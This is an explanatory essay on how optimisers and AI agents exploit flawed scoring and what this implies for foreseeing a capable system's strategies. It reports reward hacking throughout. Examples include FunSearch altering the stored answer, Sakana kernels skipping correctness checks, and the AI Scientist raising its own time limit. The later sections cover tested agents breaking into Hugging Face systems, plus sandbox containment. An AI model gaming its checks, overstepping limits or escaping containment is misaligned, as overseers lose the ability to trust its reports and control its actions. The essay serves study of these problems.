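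GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, gives each candidate a point for every test it passes. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg evolved programs that slept forever and so used none.

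In one GenProg case, the scoring program compared each candidate program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran. The scoring program gave full marks if the files were missing, so that candidate and all its peers received them. Unlike Layzell's circuits, which could affect only the voltages his instruments measured, GenProg's candidates had access to the files used to score them.

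### Why the anecdotes give no rate

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organised the collection these stories come from. They sent a call to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are largely first-hand.

This makes the individual stories fairly reliable, but they cannot show how often such things happen. Nobody counted the experiments that went as expected, people naturally sent in their strangest results, and the organisers picked the best of those. The organisers recognised that surprise is subjective and suggested a survey to measure how often researchers experience it. Their remark that badly chosen scores are "likely the most common" source of surprise is an informed opinion rather than a count. Their suggestion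 that surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems goes well beyond what 32 selected cases can support.

Researchers who discover a flaw in a simulator or scoring program usually fix it, run the experiment again and report only the final version. Exploits are therefore more common than the published literature suggests, though a collection of anecdotes overstates how common they are.

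### A sequel from machine learning

In August 2026 Lehman and Clune published a sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), with Aaron Dharna, Cong Lu, Ryan Sullivan and Victoria Krakovna, who work at universities and at Google DeepMind. It presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Scientists told 16 of the anecdotes first-hand for the collection. The others come from papers, interviews and blog posts, and in some cases the team asked the original researchers for more details.

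With one main exception, they left out staged tests of whether an AI system will deceive or threaten people, because they wanted behaviour that had appeared while researchers were working on something else. This makes the cases better evidence of what can happen unprompted, but they do not show how often it happens. Like its predecessor, the collection favours good stories, and its account of the evolved radio does not mention the ten runs that produced working oscillators.

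Some of the anecdotes are about successes, such as Krenn's quantum experiments. Many of the others involve reinforcement learning. The program that learns is called an agent, and the reward it learns to earn plays the same role as a fitness function. Flaws in the reward have similar results:

| Intended task | What scored well | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object with a robot claw, as judged by people watching video clips | Holding the claw between the camera and the object | They added visual cues to help people judge depth |
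| Explore the world of *Pokémon Red*, with a reward for each unfamiliar screen | Staying near animated flowers and water | They made the test for an unfamiliar screen stricter |
| Win small battles in *StarCraft II* | Leaving the area in which the agents had control, so that the game's own AI took over and fought | They changed what happened at the boundary |
| Hide from another team in a simulated world with no edges | Picking up a wall and running away behind it for ever | They enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it |

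In the *StarCraft II* experiment, the rewards rose just as they would have if the agents had been learning to fight. The researchers discovered that another program was doing the fighting only when they watched the battles. The radio circuits had likewise scored well with a signal that something else had generated.

The hide-and-seek agents kept finding errors in the simulator after the researchers had enclosed the area. An agent could apply a force to itself even when it was not standing on the ground, so a seeker could climb onto a box and ride it to where the hiders were sheltering. The hiders could push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall, so that the seekers could no longer use it.

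### When the simulator or judge is a neural network

Some newer simulators are neural networks that have learned to imitate a game or a physical process. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one to imitate an environment based on the video game *Doom*, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside the imitation.

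In early experiments, the controller moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing. Its movements could also make a fireball disappear after it had started to form. These tricks did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the controller reached situations unlike the network's training data, where the network's predictions were wrong. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which gave it far more information than the picture a human player sees. The learned models that chip designers use also have problems with situations unlike their training data.

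A scoring program can also be a neural network. Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues built Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe responses. Another model, the judge, estimated the probability that each response was unsafe, and this probability was the score. Some of the evolved prompts were so unlike ordinary text that they confused both models, and the judge classified safe responses as unsafe. The search's archive filled up with prompts that did not work. A judge that compared responses with each other, instead of scoring each one, worked better.

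A scoring program can also be in use for some time before a search finds its flaw. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, one standard task is to reach the Oracle, a character found somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Martin Klissarov and his colleagues trained an agent with extra rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress in the game. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, more often than any earlier method.

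The agent had stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called the yellow mold. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing appearance. Eventually a monster next to the player would look like the Oracle. The scoring program checked only for the Oracle's image beside the player, so it recorded a success.

Earlier algorithms had not found this trick in the same environment. Klissarov's team suspected that the language model's guidance had made their agent better at exploring, and so more likely to find rare features of the game. If they were right, a score that gives sensible results with a weak search may still fail with a stronger one.

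### What the sequel concludes

Dharna and colleagues conclude that optimisation does not distinguish between a brilliant idea and a loophole, and that exploits are not peculiar to any one kind of algorithm. The second point has good support, because two quite different algorithms got around the assumption that legged robots move on their feet, and did so in nearly the same way. In 2015, an evolutionary search for ways to walk without using the feet produced a six-legged robot that turned over and walked on its elbows. In 2024, researchers using reinforcement learning removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid fell, and the humanoid dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the floor.

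They also argue that large models trained on human text "supercharge" the older problems, even though such models encode much more information about what people want. The *NetHack* case is consistent with this, but the collection does not compare how often older and newer systems exploit their scores under similar conditions. It does show that information about human intentions has not been enough to prevent exploits.

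They advise testing a score repeatedly and continuing to distrust it. They doubt that fixing each exploit as it appears can reliably prevent the next one, and expect that people will need automated checks that adapt to new exploits, though they accept that a search could exploit those checks too. They do not want to eliminate all surprises, because scientific discoveries are also surprises.

### Impossible scores in mathematics

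Scoring can go wrong even in mathematics, where definitions are exact. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of computer programs, has a language model rewrite the better ones, and scores the new versions by running them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. They also observed what they called a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in how they had set up a problem.

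The clearest example comes from the first problem they tried. The aim was to find a function f that makes this quantity as large as possible:

score = (minimum, over shifts t from 0 to 1, of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)<sup>2</sup>

The top of the fraction measures how much f overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, at whichever shift gives the least overlap. Dividing by the square of the total size of f means making f bigger doesn't raise the score. Mathematicians already knew of functions that score about 0.37 and had proved that no function can score more than 0.411.

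AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up proposing a highly irregular one with an impossibly high score. The error came from numerical integration, which estimates an integral from the function's values at a limited number of points and can miss what happens between them.

Suppose f equals 1 from 0 to 1, except that a spike adds 100 to it over a width of 0.01. The spike contributes 1 to the integral, so the true value is 2. If every sample point misses the spike, the estimate is 1. The bottom of the fraction is then 1 instead of 4, so the score is four times its correct value even if the top is calculated correctly.

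Georgiev and colleagues wrote that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with limited height and a fixed step width. Such a function is constant across each step, so one value per step describes it completely and it cannot contain a spike that the scoring program misses. They had used this restriction successfully on closely related problems. On one of them, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve reduced the best known bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

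Other set-ups had similar loopholes. To enforce a rule such as "this function must be positive everywhere", a program checks a finite number of points, and the function can be negative between them. Some set-ups relied on answers from a cheap language model, which were sometimes wrong.

Another safeguard is to use the score as a guide and prove the result separately. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593. The scoring program used spheres of radius 1 and penalised any two whose centres were less than 2 apart, by the amount of the shortfall. Because computers round numbers, the total penalty may never reach exactly zero. But once it fell below about 10<sup>−20</sup>, the researchers could use known mathematical results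 to prove that an exact arrangement existed, so their claim did not depend on the program's rounding.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published results before it had discovered a flaw of this kind. In February 2025 it announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and reported very large speedups. After outside readers tested the kernels, Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited memory in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the check that their answers were correct, so they could be fast without calculating the right answer.

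### Blind variation can look like deception

The word "cheating" can describe very different processes when applied to a search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes a case in which programs that cannot reason seem to hide from a test.

Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves, with occasional mutations. He wanted to know how they evolved to withstand harmful mutations, so he needed to stop them from becoming faster at copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured its copying rate. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

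Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment, but copying rates still rose. Programs could speed up their copying by carrying out certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its descendants then gained from the task about half the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

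These programs had no way to represent a test or an experimenter. Mutations altered their instructions at random, and a few happened to link copying to particular inputs. The test deleted fast copiers without such a link, so those with one took over. Sims's twitching swimmers and the GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files arose in the same way, through random variation directed only by the scoring.

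### Searches that know something about code

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to vary programs, and Georgiev and colleagues describe its changes as informed by the logic of the parent programs and by advice from the user. In one experiment, they used it to look for small Nikodym sets, a kind of point set. When they told it that a certain smaller size was possible, without explaining how to achieve it, it immediately began to find much smaller sets than before. Thompson's genetic algorithm could not have used a hint like that, because it received only scores.

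Knowledge of code also allows new kinds of exploit. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used a language model to write short programs for problems in mathematics. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some of the programs guessed at functions in software libraries from the libraries' names. Others returned complex numbers instead of the ordinary ones the scoring program was designed for. FunSearch also found where in memory the scoring program kept the correct answer, and altered it to make the task easier.

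Random changes to a program's text would hardly ever produce a plausible call to a library, whereas the language model's changes were informed by its training. Still, the model need not have planned to cheat. FunSearch typically drew on millions of the model's suggestions and built on those that scored well, regardless of how they achieved their scores. Ofria's selection method likewise ignored how programs succeeded. An odd suggestion that happened to corrupt the scoring could therefore spread in FunSearch without the model understanding why it worked.

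Another case shows how easily people can read intention into a language model's output. In a system called ACES, one model wrote programming puzzles that were supposed to require particular skills, and a second model labelled each puzzle with the skills it needed. In one experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding code comments that named skills the puzzles did not require, and the second model included those skills in its labels. As a result, the archive appeared to contain a wide variety of difficult puzzles.

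Dharna and colleagues describe this as lying. But the first model's instructions had named the skills, so it may simply have repeated the request in a comment, as programmers often do. The flaw was that the second model treated the comments as accurate. The researchers fixed it by giving the second model only the solution's code.

### Agents that work on the scorer

The evidence for reasoning is stronger when an agent gets around an obstacle within a single run, before selection can act. The AI Scientist, an earlier system from Sakana AI and two universities, writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. When one experiment exceeded the two-hour limit its developers had set for each run, the system edited the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added a command that made its script restart itself repeatedly until it crashed.

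To change the limit, the system had to connect the failure with the line of code that caused it. This is reasoning about the test in at least a limited sense, and the change took one edit where a blind search might have needed many generations. The edit does not show that the system recognised that it was not supposed to change the limit. The second edit had no benefit, so the system did not always foresee what its changes would do.

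The flaws a search is likely to find depend partly on whether it can reason. Blind variation has difficulty finding an exploit that takes several steps if only the last one raises the score, because selection does not favour the partial versions. An agent that can read the scoring code may carry out all the steps in one attempt, but it needs some clue that the flaw exists. Sims's creatures came to exploit an error in numerical integration without such a clue, because variation produced some that twitched.

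The candidates' access to files and code matters just as much. GenProg's programs could delete the answer files, even though they did not reason, because nothing stopped them. The AI Scientist could change its time limit because its developers had left the limit in code it could edit. Restrictions that the candidates could not modify would have prevented both exploits, however they arose.

Developers can sometimes read an agent's reasoning, which was never possible with an evolved circuit. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether the language model Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of documents on programming and start-ups. It found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to test its attention. It still answered the question, so its suspicion did not lead to an exploit. Ofria's programs behaved differently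 under test without expressing any suspicion. Dharna and colleagues point out that it is still unclear how far people can trust the reasoning a language model writes down.

When agents often exploit tests, evaluators also have to decide how to count the cases they catch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. That choice changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, which is more than most differences between models would change it.

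In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR described the break-in in reports the following month. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

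## The argument that an optimiser's strategies cannot be foreseen

Writers on AI often cite evolved circuits and software exploits in support of a broader claim, that nobody can foresee the strategies of a capable optimiser. Pieced together from several authors, the argument runs as follows:

1. Searches find options that their makers missed.
2. They can do this because they act on the real system, while their makers reason about a simplified model of it.
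3. A stronger optimiser reaches more options.
4. So nobody can write a complete list of the strategies it might use.

The worry that an optimiser's strategies cannot be foreseen predates the evolved circuits. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) opens with a line from 1960, credited to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". The novelist Vernor Vinge met a version of the problem when he tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account and names the problem after him. It was published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

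Yudkowsky had already set out the reasoning in two blog posts in October 2008, which used chess as the main example and did not mention evolved circuits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the evolved radio in *Superintelligence* (2014) to illustrate how a search can meet its formal criterion in a way its users never intended. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues cited the radio as a case of reward hacking, the usual name for evaluator exploits in machine learning. They compared such exploits to software bugs and expected them to become more likely as agents and their available strategies became more complicated.

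### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008), who played about two games of chess a year, imagined playing against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. If he could predict each of Kasparov's moves, he could play at least as well as Kasparov by making those moves himself. Since he can't play that well, he can't predict the moves, though he can predict that Kasparov will win.

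In *Belief in Intelligence*, published the next day, Yudkowsky asked what such a prediction contains. Suppose Kasparov plays Mr G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky would guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he could see, so in any given position his guess would be the same for both. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, and would be wrong if Kasparov drew or lost.

His other example was a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he confidently expects to arrive. He needs to know that his friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city, but he doesn't need to know where they start.

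*Expected Creative Surprises* uses a thought experiment to distinguish this kind of unpredictability from randomness. For every position, Yudkowsky writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move. A computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn, Yudkowsky has the same expectations about the computer's next move as he would have about Kasparov's. He would still easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

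Suppose he gives a 5 per cent chance to a move that seems to throw away the queen. In that position the computer makes the move one time in twenty, for no reason, and Yudkowsky is delighted. Kasparov makes it only if it looks better to him than everything else. Arbital writes this as an inequality, for a player who chooses move z:

EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y

Here EU[y] is the player's own estimate of how likely y is to lead to a win. When a strong player makes a surprising move, the inequality means the move is probably better than the onlooker thought. The computer's random choices don't satisfy this inequality, so its surprising moves are probably bad.

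Arbital calls the resulting uncertainty "Vingean uncertainty", in which people are less confident about a clever agent's exact actions but more confident about the outcome. It depends on people's inability to work out everything that follows from their own beliefs. Someone who could trace every possible game would already know how often each player wins.

An evolutionary algorithm is partly like the random computer and partly like Kasparov. A surprising mutation is probably harmful, because it is random. A surprising circuit that comes first out of 50 in a real test is more like the queen sacrifice, because the test has already eliminated most of the designs that are odd but perform badly. The waveforms on Thompson's oscilloscope looked absurd, but the rising scores were a good reason to take them seriously.

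### What the chess argument proves

Yampolskiy presents unpredictability as an impossibility result. The chess argument does prove something, but less than the phrase suggests. It shows that a weaker player cannot name all of a stronger player's moves unaided. Someone with a second copy of a chess program can often learn its next move by running the copy in the same position. That person would then play as well as the program, as the argument requires, but only by borrowing its ability. (Copying works less well for evolved hardware, as the tone circuit's move to a second chip showed.)

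The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because failing to predict someone's exact actions is not in itself a sign that they are cleverer than you. *Expected Creative Surprises* points out that predicting Kasparov's exact moves would require reproducing his mistakes as well as his skill, which is more a matter of psychology than of chess. Nobody can predict every move of an equal or a beginner either.

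Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* questioned whether the situation was remarkable. One compared Kasparov with a pinball machine, where nobody can calculate the ball's path but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the chances of a bounce to the left or right at each bumper are enough to work out where the ball will end up, whereas a weak player who could only estimate the chances of each of Kasparov's moves would also need to know that Kasparov is trying to win in order to predict that he will.

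The thermostat is a better counterexample. Someone who sets one to 20 °C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. One reader argued that all control systems work like this and that there is nothing mysterious about them. That seems right, and it means that anything that corrects its own errors can have predictable results and unpredictable actions. But a thermostat's strategy is obvious, since it can only switch the heating on or off, and only the timing is unknown, whereas Kasparov's strategy is also unknown.

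The airport and chess examples both assume a known goal and an agent good enough to reach it. Neither assumption was certain to hold in the Sussex experiments. Many people doubted that the tone search would succeed, and half of Layzell's runs failed to produce a working oscillator. When an optimiser is weak, the outcome can be hard to predict as well as the strategy.

When an optimiser is strong enough for its outcome to be predictable, one can predict only that it will score highly. In chess, a high score is what spectators mean by success, because the rules define winning. Layzell's radio circuits, however, scored well without oscillating. Yudkowsky's passenger knows that his friend wants to reach the airport, but someone who sets up a search knows only the fitness function and may be wrong about what results it will produce.

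### Surprise without superior intelligence

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

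An agent can become uncontainable by being more intelligent than people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* says a system less competent than people overall can also be uncontainable if it searches a part of the space of options that people handle badly. It says most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this second case.

The genetic algorithm Thompson used to evolve the Sussex circuits contained no knowledge of electronics and could not have designed the equipment that tested its candidates. Its result was hard to foresee because people are bad at working out how a hundred cells connected in loops will behave without a clock. The case is therefore poor evidence about how a more intelligent agent would behave, but it shows that an optimiser doesn't have to be intelligent to find something its makers wouldn't have thought of.

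A companion article, *Strong uncontainability*, describes a more extreme version. A person from the tenth century who was asked how people in the twentieth might cool a house could suggest moving somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning. Even if they saw the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to think it would work until someone explained how pressure affects temperature and how electricity drives a compressor.

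The tone circuit comes close to this. An engineer given its 1,800 bits in 1995 could have simulated the logic, seen it settle within tens of nanoseconds, and wrongly concluded that the circuit could not tell the tones apart. NASA's bent-wire antenna is different, because anyone with a suitable simulator could have confirmed in advance that it would work. The three-photon experiment that Krenn's program designed is also different, because physicists could check it with pen and paper.

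Arbital attributes strong uncontainability to an agent that knows facts people don't. Thompson's search had no such knowledge, but it tested circuits on a real chip, where those facts affected the results it measured. Access to a real system can therefore replace knowledge of it, if the search can run enough tests.

### A rare effect and many tests

A simple calculation shows how much the number of tests matters. Suppose that a fraction p of all candidates happens to use some unplanned effect. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. So:

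chance of finding the effect = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−pn</sup>

Suppose each test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the effect. The 250,000 tests in Thompson's search would then find it with a probability of about 92 per cent, while a person who tried 100 designs by hand would find it with a probability of about 0.1 per cent. The 1 in 100,000 figure is invented, so the 92 per cent is not an estimate for the real chip, but the example shows how a search can be very likely to find an effect that a designer would almost certainly miss.

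A search with a hundred times as many tests has the same chance of finding an effect a hundred times rarer. To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than 1 candidate in 100,000 uses an effect, an experimenter needs about 300,000 tests without seeing it.

The same formula shows why the kind of strategy, such as using an unplanned effect, is easier to foresee than the particular strategy. Suppose there are a thousand such effects, and each occurs in 1 candidate in 100 million. If no candidate uses more than one, then 1 in 100,000 uses some effect, and the search still has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. But its chance of finding any given effect is only about 1 in 400.

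Evolution does not make independent tests, however, because children resemble their parents. Thompson and colleagues explain that a population can't stray far from its best designs without losing them. They cite a formula by Eigen and Schuster, who studied the evolution of molecules, for the highest mutation rate at which an infinite population without crossover keeps its hold on a good string:

m = ln σ / l

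In this formula, m is the mutation rate per bit, l is the string's length, and σ is the factor by which selection favours the best string over the average of the rest. For values of σ from 2 to 20, the limit is between 0.7 and 3 mutations per string. Crossover and unused bits raise this limit somewhat, and Thompson and colleagues recommended between 1 and 5 mutations per string. The later tone experiment used 2.7, so most new candidates in the converged population were close copies of earlier ones.

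Testing near copies of a circuit can make a rare effect harder to find. If the 50 circuits in each generation were so alike that they counted as one independent test, Thompson's search would have included only 5,000 independent tests, and its chance of finding the effect would fall from 92 to about 5 per cent.

Selection can also make a rare effect much easier to find. Suppose an effect requires 20 particular bits out of 1,800 to have the right values. About one random string in a million has them all, so 250,000 independent tests would succeed about 21 per cent of the time. But if each correct bit raises the score a little, a search that starts with half of the 20 bits right, flips one random bit per test and keeps every improvement will find the effect in about 5,300 tests on average. If the score rises only when all 20 bits are right, selection doesn't help.

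The formula can therefore be badly wrong in either direction, depending largely on whether half-finished versions of a strategy score better than nothing. That is hard to know before running the search, especially if nobody has thought of the strategy.

### Thompson had expected something like this

One objection to the claim that searches find what their makers missed is that Thompson hadn't missed the chip's physics. He deliberately removed the usual design rules so that evolution could use it. At a workshop in Lausanne in October 1995, he, Inman Harvey and Philip Husbands presented a paper with several forecasts of what unconstrained evolution would do. Later experiments by Thompson and his colleagues happened to test them.

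| Forecast in 1995 | Later result |
|---|---|
| A circuit evolved on a real chip will draw on delays, parasitic capacitance, cross-talk and similar properties | Delays were essential to the tone circuit, and stray capacitance is the leading suspect for its timer |
| Such a circuit will be sensitive to changes in those properties | The tone circuit drifted with temperature and did worse on a second chip |
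| Varying the conditions during the tests can make circuits tolerant of them | Some robustness evolved in four of five cases |
| Further evolution can adapt a circuit to different hardware | A hundred more generations restored perfect performance elsewhere on the chip |
| Even tolerant circuits can exploit the hardware's details much more than conventional ones do | The robust circuit of 2000 behaved exactly like its digital simulation |

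Four of the five did well. The last did not, although a single circuit can't refute a claim about what is possible.

*Expected Creative Surprises* offers a useful way to judge forecasts like these, by their calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 90 per cent likely happen 90 per cent of the time. If a chess position has 37 legal moves, anyone can give each move a probability of 1 in 37 and be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about chess. A good forecaster also discriminates, which means giving high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers and gets nine right is more informative than someone who is 80 per cent sure of each and gets eight right, though both are calibrated.

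By this standard, the 1995 paper distinguished well between kinds of strategy but hardly at all between particular strategies. A defender of the argument can accept this, because the argument's conclusion is about lists of particular strategies, but must then give up the more dramatic version, in which the tone circuit completely surprised everyone. Layzell's radio is better evidence for that version because he had not wanted a receiver, though he too had guarded against one outside signal, mains hum.

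Another objection is that the famous cases were selected, so they can't show how often optimisers find unforeseen strategies. One well-documented case still shows that searches sometimes find options their makers missed, though not that a particular search probably will. A fairer test would be to write down the expected strategies before a run, repeat the run many times, and count the results that weren't on the list. The 1995 paper at least contains a written forecast that can be compared with results, but it covers very few circuits.

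### Surprises inside a complete model

The argument is that searches surprise their makers because they act on the real system instead of a model. This explains the tone circuit, the radio and many of the software exploits, where the code did something its programmers hadn't realised it would do. But it can't explain every case, because some of the greatest surprises came from systems whose makers had a complete model.

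In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go has short, exact rules and no physical effects, such as stray capacitance, for a program to exploit. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, though Go players learn to play it only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. Poker has equally clear rules, and in 2017 a program called Libratus beat champion players partly by making very large bets that top players did not use at the time.

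In these cases, as with Krenn's quantum experiments and the evolved antennas, people knew all the rules but not everything that followed from them. The argument therefore needs two explanations for why strategies are not foreseen. Makers may leave facts out of their model, and they may fail to see what the model implies.

These gaps need different remedies. Adding stray capacitance to a simulator supplies a missing fact, but no extra fact would have let AlphaGo's makers foresee its move. They would have needed to search more of the game themselves, which they could do before the match because the rules are the same in training. Someone who evolves a circuit on a real chip can face both gaps at once.

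### Does more strength mean more options?

AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned entirely by playing against itself, shows how a list of expected strategies can become outdated. Go players have developed standard corner patterns, called joseki, over a very long time. According to Silver, the program rediscovered during its 40 days of training all the joseki that people played. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study and use.

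For part of the training, a list written by human experts would have described the program's corner play quite well, but the list became less accurate as the program grew stronger. Silver thought it should be "no surprise" that such systems make discoveries if people leave them running, so he too found this kind of result predictable, although he was speaking after the event.

A stronger optimiser does not gain options without limit. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that even a system with arbitrarily high ability and unlimited computing power would have to obey the laws of physics. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. People can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will ever do this, because they know the rules of chemistry and where those rules come from. It also suggests a weaker argument,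 that the apparent absence of aliens would be harder to explain if some clever trick allowed travel faster than light.

In small enough settings, more strength makes no difference. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw with a person who knows the game. Settings in which strength does matter are called *rich domains*. A domain is rich if its space of options is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and if its known rules don't let people easily set absolute limits on what can happen. For most people, chess meets the first condition, while a real chip at room temperature meets both.

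It is easier to say what a stronger player won't do. Yudkowsky could be fairly sure that Kasparov would never make a move that allowed checkmate on the next turn, whereas a beginner might. But it is harder to say which of the remaining good moves the stronger player will choose.

### Blind search and planning

A sceptic may also object that evolved circuits are weak evidence about agents that plan. A planner works out what an action will do before taking it, which a genetic algorithm cannot do. Some of the differences between the two make a planner's strategies easier to foresee, while others make them harder.

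A blind search has to build and score every intermediate design, which gives people a chance to watch. Thompson had photographs of the tone circuit's output at many stages, and found an early ancestor that helped to explain the final version. But a planner can consider and reject thousands of options internally, so the first step people see may already be part of a finished plan, and they may have less warning.

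On the other hand, a planner's choices make sense as means to an end. A thought experiment on Arbital describes finding a huge alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If it had superconducting cables, people could guess that these carried power efficiently, because power is useful for so many purposes. This illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. People may be surer of such an agent's intermediate steps than of its final goal.

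The products of blind search don't offer the same clues. The tone circuit's grey cells looked useless, and thinking about what a tone detector needs would not have suggested them. So it may be easier to guess what kind of thing a planner will do than what a blind search will do, but harder to catch the planner partway through.

### Can anyone make the list complete?

*Real is rich* argues that almost every real-world problem is a rich domain, because real things are connected to so many other real things. Its example is chess, which a player could win without playing well. The player might annoy the opponent, bribe them with sweets, drug them, move pieces while they look away, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as though the opponent had cheated. A machine might reach the internet by forcing badly designed circuits to act as a radio.

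That last example resembles Layzell's experiment but requires much more. His circuits amplified a signal already in the room and sent nothing, while joining a wireless network takes a long exchange of correctly formatted messages. A system that already understood radio and networks might find a way to do this much more easily than a blind search would.

The last item on the list is achieving the purpose of the win by "some entirely different path". Like the end of the Sussex group's list of physical effects, this item allows for unforeseen possibilities, which is honest but gives a tester nothing specific to check.

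*Real is rich* formally claims that people should assign at least a one-in-three chance to a superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are extremely narrow, such as only reporting whether a mathematical statement has a proof. This claim is more modest than the paper's examples. The one-in-three figure is a judgement, and it leaves up to a two-in-three chance that people could foresee all the system's possible strategies.

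A practical engineer may reply that nobody needs a complete list of strategies, because a ban can exclude a whole class of them without naming any. The Japanese researchers who banned feedback loops did not have to imagine every circuit that could misuse one. A proof can also make a complete list unnecessary. When AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one, a mathematical proof guaranteed that the arrangement was possible, however the program had found it.

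This reply is strong where the ban or the proof covers everything that matters, and weaker where people have to assume that they have closed every route. *Strong uncontainability* considers an advanced AI system in a computational sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside. It asks how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that the system was truly contained if it had no rich channels to the outside. It suggests figures of 20 and 80 per cent to show how wide the disagreement might be, and does not choose between them.

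Collecting past exploits can at least make the list longer. Dharna and colleagues have opened a public repository for new anecdotes, and they argue that recognising surprising behaviour as a general feature of learning systems will help people to anticipate it. Testers could use the collection to check new systems for known exploits. This would presumably work best for exploits that recur, such as those that use errors at the edge of a simulated world, and worst for those that depend on one laboratory's equipment.

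Many exploits are also fragile, so varied tests can remove them. Suppose again that 1 candidate in 100,000 uses an unplanned effect, and that each of these has an even chance of still scoring well under any one new condition. If candidates must pass under five independent conditions, only 1 in 32 of the exploits will survive. This lowers the rate to 1 in 3.2 million, and the chance of finding at least one in 250,000 independent tests from 92 to about 8 per cent.

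But a search 32 times as long brings the chance back to 92 per cent, and any exploit it finds will work under all five conditions. Selection would probably find one sooner, because a candidate that passes under three conditions scores better than one that passes under two. Varied tests therefore increase the searching needed to find an exploit, and testers have to keep adding conditions as optimisers get stronger.
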